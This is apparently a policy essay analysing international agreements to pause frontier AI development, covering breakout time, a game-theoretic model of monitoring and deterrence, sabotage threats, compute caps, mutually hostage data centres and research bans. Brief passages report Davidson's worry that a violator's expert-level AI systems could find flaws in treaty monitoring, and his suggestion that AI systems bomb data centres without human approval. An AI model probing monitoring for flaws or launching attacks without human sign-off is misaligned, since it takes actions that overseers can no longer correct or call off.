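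Under the proposal, the supervising body could also lower the ceiling later. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the body might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model. If someone released a dangerous open model, it could cut the number of chips each owner may hold. These rules would protect the margin, but compliant companies would lose models and chips because of what others had published. A state that wanted the agreement to collapse could make compliance unbearable by releasing one method after another.

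The author admits that one year is an arbitrary minimum. Kennedy did not wait for an annual meeting, and a year would have been much too short to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Negotiators would have a firmer basis for choosing a margin if they could work out how likely inspectors were to find a violation in that time.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much breakout time makes restraint last. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, by picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes a share d of the gap each month, so if the gap is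 G, the follower advances at speed a + d·G.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

rate of change of G = −a − d·G

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) · e^(−d·t) − a/d

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. Setting it to zero gives e^(d·T\*) = 1 + d·G₀/a, and so

T\* = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d·G₀/a

Here T\* is the catch-up time, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

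The lead in the ordinary sense is the number of months by which the follower trails while both are moving. If it is keeping pace, that is G₀ / (a + d·G₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

T\* ÷ lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 for a follower that does all its own research and grows as the follower relies more on copying. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, the ratio must be 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. About 80% of the follower's progress at the time of the halt would then come from diffusion. With those values and a starting gap of 100 units, the catch-up goes like this:

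| Months after the leader halts | Remaining gap | Follower's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months but takes another six to close the rest, because there is less and less left to copy.

The 80% diffusion share follows from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the lead is six months and catch-up takes 12. If catch-up still took 12 months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The full model also lets research accelerate as AI improves and compute grows. Fitted to the same lead and catch-up time, it gives a diffusion share of 81% and a value of d of 10.6% a month.

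A leader acting alone could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead as long as its research moved at least as fast as the follower's own. In the full model, this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But with so little research, its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

### The game between two paused countries

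Under an agreement, both countries have stopped and either might secretly resume. Gan gives each possible outcome a value to each country:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These values come from simpler ones. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4. The two split control equally unless one breaks out alone, in which case it gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing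 whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0.

Monitoring produces findings at random, averaging m a month. If a violator needs w months to succeed, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−m·w). A country that learns of a violation in time would restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The violator would then get 1.0 as well.

For the agreement to hold, cheating has to be worth no more than complying:

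e^(−m·w) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−m·w)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to m·w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring must also cost each country no more than it gains from the agreement. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and the model sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The two conditions are compatible only if

w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan defines the critical window as the shortest breakout time at which an agreement is worth the cost of monitoring it closely enough to deter a breakout.

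### A window that shrinks while everyone complies

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, well over 6.89 months. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, and the model assumes that total compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

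| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of complying after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, each country would do better by racing, which is worth 1.0. The window passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date the agreement can hold in this example, whereas Plan A's pause would last five years. A detection standard set at the start would also go out of date. Inspectors who found a violation within ten months would meet a one-year standard, but if the violation began in month 12, they would be more than a month too late.

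Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement, and a slow response shortens it. The next table gives the last month at which it can hold.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | One month to respond | Two months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never | never |

The top-left figure reflects the proposed pause's 36-month length. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended.

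If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline agreement would last only to month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, the pause would be safer and so worth more to each, and the agreement would last to month 25.5.

### Rivals closer in strength

The baseline follower is weak. Its own research runs at 13% of the speed that the leader would reach at the same capability, which in the model is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Rivals that depend less on copying leave much less time:

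| Follower's research speed, relative to the leader's | Progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 | never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | none | 4.4 | never |

Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh of America's compute, well above the baseline's 1.7%. Under the model's square-root rule, China would then do research at about 0.38 of the leader's speed. That falls between the second and third rows and would end the agreement at around month four. Chinese laboratories may get less from each chip and may spread their chips over more projects, but the baseline still seems to overstate how long the agreement would last.

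Between countries with equal capability, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so the window depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose a lead worth 12 months of work at the start of the pause would be decisive. After t months, a secret project could build it in

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−t/12)) months

which is 7.0 months at month 12 and 3.9 at month 24. The agreement could hold until month 12.4. If six months' worth of work were decisive, it could never start.

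If the leader expected to end up with 55% of control after a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating and more from breaking out, and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60% it would fall to month 2.9.

### How far to trust the result

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The agreement game also uses milder risks than the model's own simulation of AI development, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries a 2.3% chance. With those figures, a country that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder case, where unrestrained development by one country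 alone would carry a 25% risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The 18.9-month figure therefore deserves little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow and on more compute speeding up research. The window could shrink even faster than the model implies, since the model leaves out any improvement in algorithms during the pause.

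In the model, being overtaken also counts as defeat. In the baseline, a follower that cheated for the whole 36 months would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken would matter only if a temporary lead were useful, for example in a war or a negotiation. If victory went to the first country to reach the top, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and the agreement would be safer than it appears from the dates.

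Deterrence also demands surprisingly little detection. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, so 68% would succeed. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as the model does, but not for one that overrates its chance of escaping or cares more about winning than the payoffs assume. The alternative is to ask how long the window must be for inspectors to catch most violations. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, the formula gives:

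| Response window | Chance of a finding in time |
|---|---|
| 6.9 months | 32% |
| 12 months | 49% |
| 24 months | 74% |
| 36 months | 86% |
| 41 months | 90% |

These figures support the proposal for two to three years better than the argument about annual meetings does. But they depend on the model's invented monitoring cost. If monitoring cost a quarter as much, a 12-month window would give a 93% chance.

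The model assumes that findings are always true and that monitoring costs only money. But the access inspectors need may expose military and commercial secrets, which could make an agreement unattractive even if there were enough money for monitoring. Even when both conditions hold, two countries that each expect the other to race will still race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Other strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage rather than on the parties' willingness to pay for monitoring. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them or to escape control. They argue that a moratorium without the threat of force would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

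Responses would escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and a rival could sabotage the work meanwhile. They also expect the threat of attack to persuade states to accept inspections, because a government would have less to fear if it could show that its data centres only served the public. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

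Sabotage would change two terms in the breakout condition. Governments that had prepared an attack could act quickly, and damage to the data centre would lengthen the breakout itself. Sabotage would also reduce the payoff for a violator caught in time. If that payoff fell from 1.0 to 0 in the game above, the critical window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and the baseline agreement could last until about month 31. Deterrence would then need inspectors to catch only 22% of breakouts in time, so it would depend even more on the violator's fear. The threat works best against large, known data centres and much less well against undiscovered sites.

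AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals could not see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. A government might take chips bought for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence and attack them. It might also miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips. The article's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 although it came from a known company. The example is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the low-cost model behind R1 a few weeks earlier. The officials had missed public information, whereas a government keeping a project secret would publish nothing.

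Sudden jumps in progress would make the problem worse, because the time for spies to notice a project and governments to stop it might run out before anyone had a clear picture. AI Frontiers describes how each side might then expect its rival to attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough, and decide to attack first. Spying on a laboratory to judge its progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could itself start a confrontation.

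An agreement with inspectors would reduce these errors but not remove them. Suppose the monitoring system had a 2% chance each month, an invented figure, of producing a convincing false alarm. The chance of at least one over a three-year pause would be 52%. In Gan's game, a government that believed the alarm would restart development and end the pause. Under mutual sabotage, it might attack a data centre where no violation had occurred. Waiting for a second source would prevent many such mistakes, but decisions would take longer.

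## Ways to lengthen breakout time, and what each costs

Negotiators can widen the margin by making a violation take longer or by helping the other parties notice and respond sooner. Some measures do one but weaken the other. For example, gathering chips into a few inspected sites makes a seizure obvious, but it also gives whoever seizes them a large, well-connected cluster.

### Capping, gathering or dismantling the chips

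The MIRI draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as the chips are tracked, but its governing council, initially the United States and China, could limit yearly output. Scher and colleagues want any such limit to let members replace worn-out chips and add some for approved uses, but not stockpile chips to use after leaving.

A cap on chips prevents a growing stock from shortening the computation part of breakout time. The paused firm in the worked cases, with 500,000 chips, needed a week to a month of preparation and then two to six months of computation. If its stock grew a hundredfold, the computation would take less than two days, and nearly all the remaining breakout time would be preparation. But a cap does little if methods keep improving. At r = 3, three years of progress would cut the same computation to a week or less on the original chips. A cap would also deprive customers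 of the services that additional chips could have provided.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members would have to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

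Gathering chips at a few sites would not delay a government that had already expelled the inspectors, since switched-off chips need only hours or days to restart. It would make it easier for other governments to watch the sites and, if necessary, disable them. Gathering fails if a state never declares some of its chips. Military and intelligence data centres are another weak point, because the draft allows less intrusive checks there. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair.

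Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would add the most time, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time if algorithms did not improve, but they chose monitoring instead. They think governments can track chips and check their use, so they are not convinced the extra time is worth shutting down every AI chip. Letting countries keep their chips also gives them a reason to join, much as countries without nuclear weapons can run reactors under IAEA inspection. Replacing the chips alone would cost roughly $600 billion, based on 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide and the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, though newer chips do the same work for less.

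The reader of Plan A who favoured dismantling the supply chain also wanted to scatter the teams that know how to build it. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he saw hidden chips as a problem. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, where legal laboratories would have far more, but it might gain a lot in a world with almost no other compute. He imagined a secret project in 2040 that had improved its methods 10- to 100-fold since 2030 and was a few years from automating AI research, while talks on restarting legal development dragged on.

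At half of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If methods improved as much as Kokotajlo imagined, a year's work would be equivalent to 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP with 2030 methods. He did not think it was obvious which plan would work better. Dismantling makes most sense if inspectors have already found nearly all the chips, because it would not slow a project that had kept hidden chips.

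### What piles up during a pause

Plan A does the opposite, holding back software from about 2030 while companies keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI, objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this makes a very fast restart possible. Using the AI Futures Project's figures, he calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He understands the group to estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

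The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a slightly higher figure. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 levels of compute.

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Duration if the deal fails in 2033 | Duration if it fails in 2040 |
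|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are probably too low. They extend a rule about losing some compute to cover a 10,000-fold gain, and the steps of a training run must happen in sequence, however many chips are used. But even 30 days is less than the two months governments needed to decide and act in the earlier example.

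Over time, companies would also publish methods that the governments then banned, and a violator could adopt all of them at once. More countries and companies would own enough compute for a restart, so each would have more rivals to fear.

Davidson's objection matters less to people who expect disaster. If an intelligence explosion at today's scale were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could add at most one percentage point of risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

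### Data centres that a rival can disable

The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival regularly sent them an encrypted message to continue. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. This would make the growth in compute reversible, because a violator would lose its new data centres.

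Every step would have to be fast. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, spending even a few days checking evidence could take too long, and the violator might copy its model weights elsewhere before the attack. Davidson worries that a violator with millions of expert-level AI systems could find flaws in the monitoring, so he wants AI systems everywhere to refuse such work. He also suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from the region that hosts its data centres, so that they could not defend the centres.

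A third power would complicate this further. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centres where the United States could destroy them and others where China could. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy its share, and China and Europe together could start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres, since it would expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would here protect the violator. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could quickly rebuild. In Plan A's world of the late 2030s, Davidson writes, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

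China would have an extra reason to hesitate before attacking American chips. According to Davidson, Plan A gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20% by 2040. Each country would also store some chips where the other could not reach them, and the United States would hold 80% of those chips to China's 8%. If each country destroyed the chips it could reach, America's lead would grow from about two to one to ten to one. A Chinese leader would order the attack only if they believed that a fast intelligence explosion endangered everyone, including China.

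Davidson suggests removing human hesitation by having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. That would save days, but nobody could call off an attack triggered by a false alarm.

Withholding the messages would be a gentler response, since the chips could start again later. But engineers would have to decide how long a chip may run without a message. With a one-day limit, a faulty cable or a political quarrel could shut down much of a country's economy, while a one-month limit would give a violator enough time for every explosion in the table.

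### Letting software grow instead

Davidson would start with the reverse of Plan A, banning new compute and chip factories and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. He admits two drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, and software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects. He is not sure which kind of growth is safer, but he thinks it wiser to start with the choice that is easier to reverse. Governments could later allow more chips fairly easily, but they would struggle to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to depend on.

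Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project when commenting on a draft. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies by citing the group's supplementary material and the threat of mutual destruction. In *Suggestions For Further Work*, the group proposes a new scenario that would limit capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and says this would be easier to enforce than its own version. It adds that governments might need such a limit anyway if restricting large experiments did not slow software progress enough. A contributor who worked on *AI 2040* for months prefers tight limits on the supply of compute, and guesses that in many cases these would gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

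Much of the objection still holds after those replies. There is a strong case for starting with a compute cap, because a cap that proves too strict delays construction by a few years, while one that comes too late may be impossible to impose. But a cap relies heavily on methods improving slowly, and Davidson's version would deliberately allow progress in methods to continue.

### Banning research or publishing it

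The MIRI draft and Plan A take opposite approaches to slowing that progress. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on methods for training outside monitored sites. It would also restrict work on better AI chips, partly because efficient chips use less power and make a hidden site harder to find. A technical division would classify this research as prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would remain unrestricted.

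They argue that a secret project could then learn little from the outside world and would have to make its own discoveries with few staff and chips. They also want the restrictions to cover kinds of AI other than deep learning, some of which might need so little compute that a chip limit would not stop them. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue such alternatives unnoticed, and that some progress will happen despite the ban.

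Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this openness the main way the parties would settle their rules. The AI Futures Project argues that ideas are very hard to contain, and that companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep to themselves. Governments would also favour progress that secret projects cannot easily copy. The group concedes that if this research led to a new kind of AI, secret projects would get it at once and nobody could take it back.

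In a discussion of the plan, one critic doubted that ending secrecy would slow discovery, because most advances in AI, including the transformer, came from researchers who gave their results away. He wanted penalties for sharing discoveries, and American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant answered that both governments would then know of powerful methods the public did not, and each could secretly use them. A third warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

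Much of this dispute depends on whether useful discoveries need large experiments. One participant guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small secret project could use little of the research published under Plan A, and the MIRI draft's limit on training would prevent most progress even without a research ban. If most progress comes from small experiments, violators could use the methods published under Plan A, and the MIRI draft would depend on policing thousands of people.

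One reason to begin with some secrecy is that governments can lift a research ban later but cannot withdraw a published method. The AI Futures Project itself lists "filtered transparency" as a variant that might be easier to agree on politically.

### Limits that tighten, and the price of leaving

Because neither approach would stop progress completely, the MIRI draft lets its technical body lower the training limits. Staff would test models trained under supervision with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see what those amounts of compute could now produce. In an emergency, the body could tighten a limit at once, under the same 30-day rule that covers changes to the definition of restricted research.

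The training ceiling can be lowered only so far before small, unmonitored clusters can reach it. To keep the same capability out of reach at r = 3, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about four years. A cluster of 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week or two. If a research ban slowed progress in methods to r = 1.5, the same fall would take about 11 years, so the limit would stay useful for longer.

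The tests could also underestimate what a violator could do, because supervised runs may use only techniques on an approved list and a violator might have better ones. Each council member has a veto, so a government preparing a breakout could block the tighter limit. Lower limits would mainly burden laboratories that obey them, and would not weaken existing models.

The MIRI draft's strictest rule requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during its 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with comparable duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

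In the worked cases, an actor that kept its chips needed 2.5 to 7 months, while a state without data centres needed 18 months to 11 years. A departing state that obeyed the rule would move from the first range to the second, probably near the top because it would also have lost its chipmaking equipment. A state that ignored the rule would lose only the element of surprise. The rule therefore gives a government that wants to resume development a reason to break out without notice instead of leaving lawfully, and it might discourage some governments from joining.

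The stronger safeguards that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft would work without the departing state's cooperation. Besides mutual shut-off switches, they mention chips that need a licence renewed by several governments, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Both resemble Plan A's arrangement and have the same weakness, because whoever controls the licence or the site could use that control in an unrelated dispute.

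### What each measure changes

The table compares these measures with two from earlier sections, deleting the strongest models and paying researchers to do other work.

| Measure | Part of the time affected | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip production | Experiments and training | Fewer AI services | Better methods need fewer chips |
| Gathering chips in inspected sites | Detection and response | Intrusive access, moving small clusters | Undeclared chips |
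| Dismantling chips and factories | Preparation | About $600 billion of chips, plus lost services | Hidden chips become more valuable |
| Data centres within a rival's reach | Response, and training after an attack | Dependence on a rival | Hesitation or a false alarm |
| Banning research | Experiments and training, increasingly over time | Lost science and free expression | Small groups work unnoticed |
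| Publishing research | Experiments and training, if it slows discovery | Secrets shared with everyone | A discovery that needs few chips |
| Tightening training limits | The distance from permitted to dangerous AI | Burdens on compliant laboratories | Vetoes, or limits too low to monitor |
| Duties on withdrawal | Preparation | Fewer willing members | The departing state refuses |
| Deleting the strongest models | Main run and further training | Lost services | Hidden copies |
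| Paying researchers to do other work | Preparation, if teams disperse | Salaries | Teams stay together or advise outsiders |
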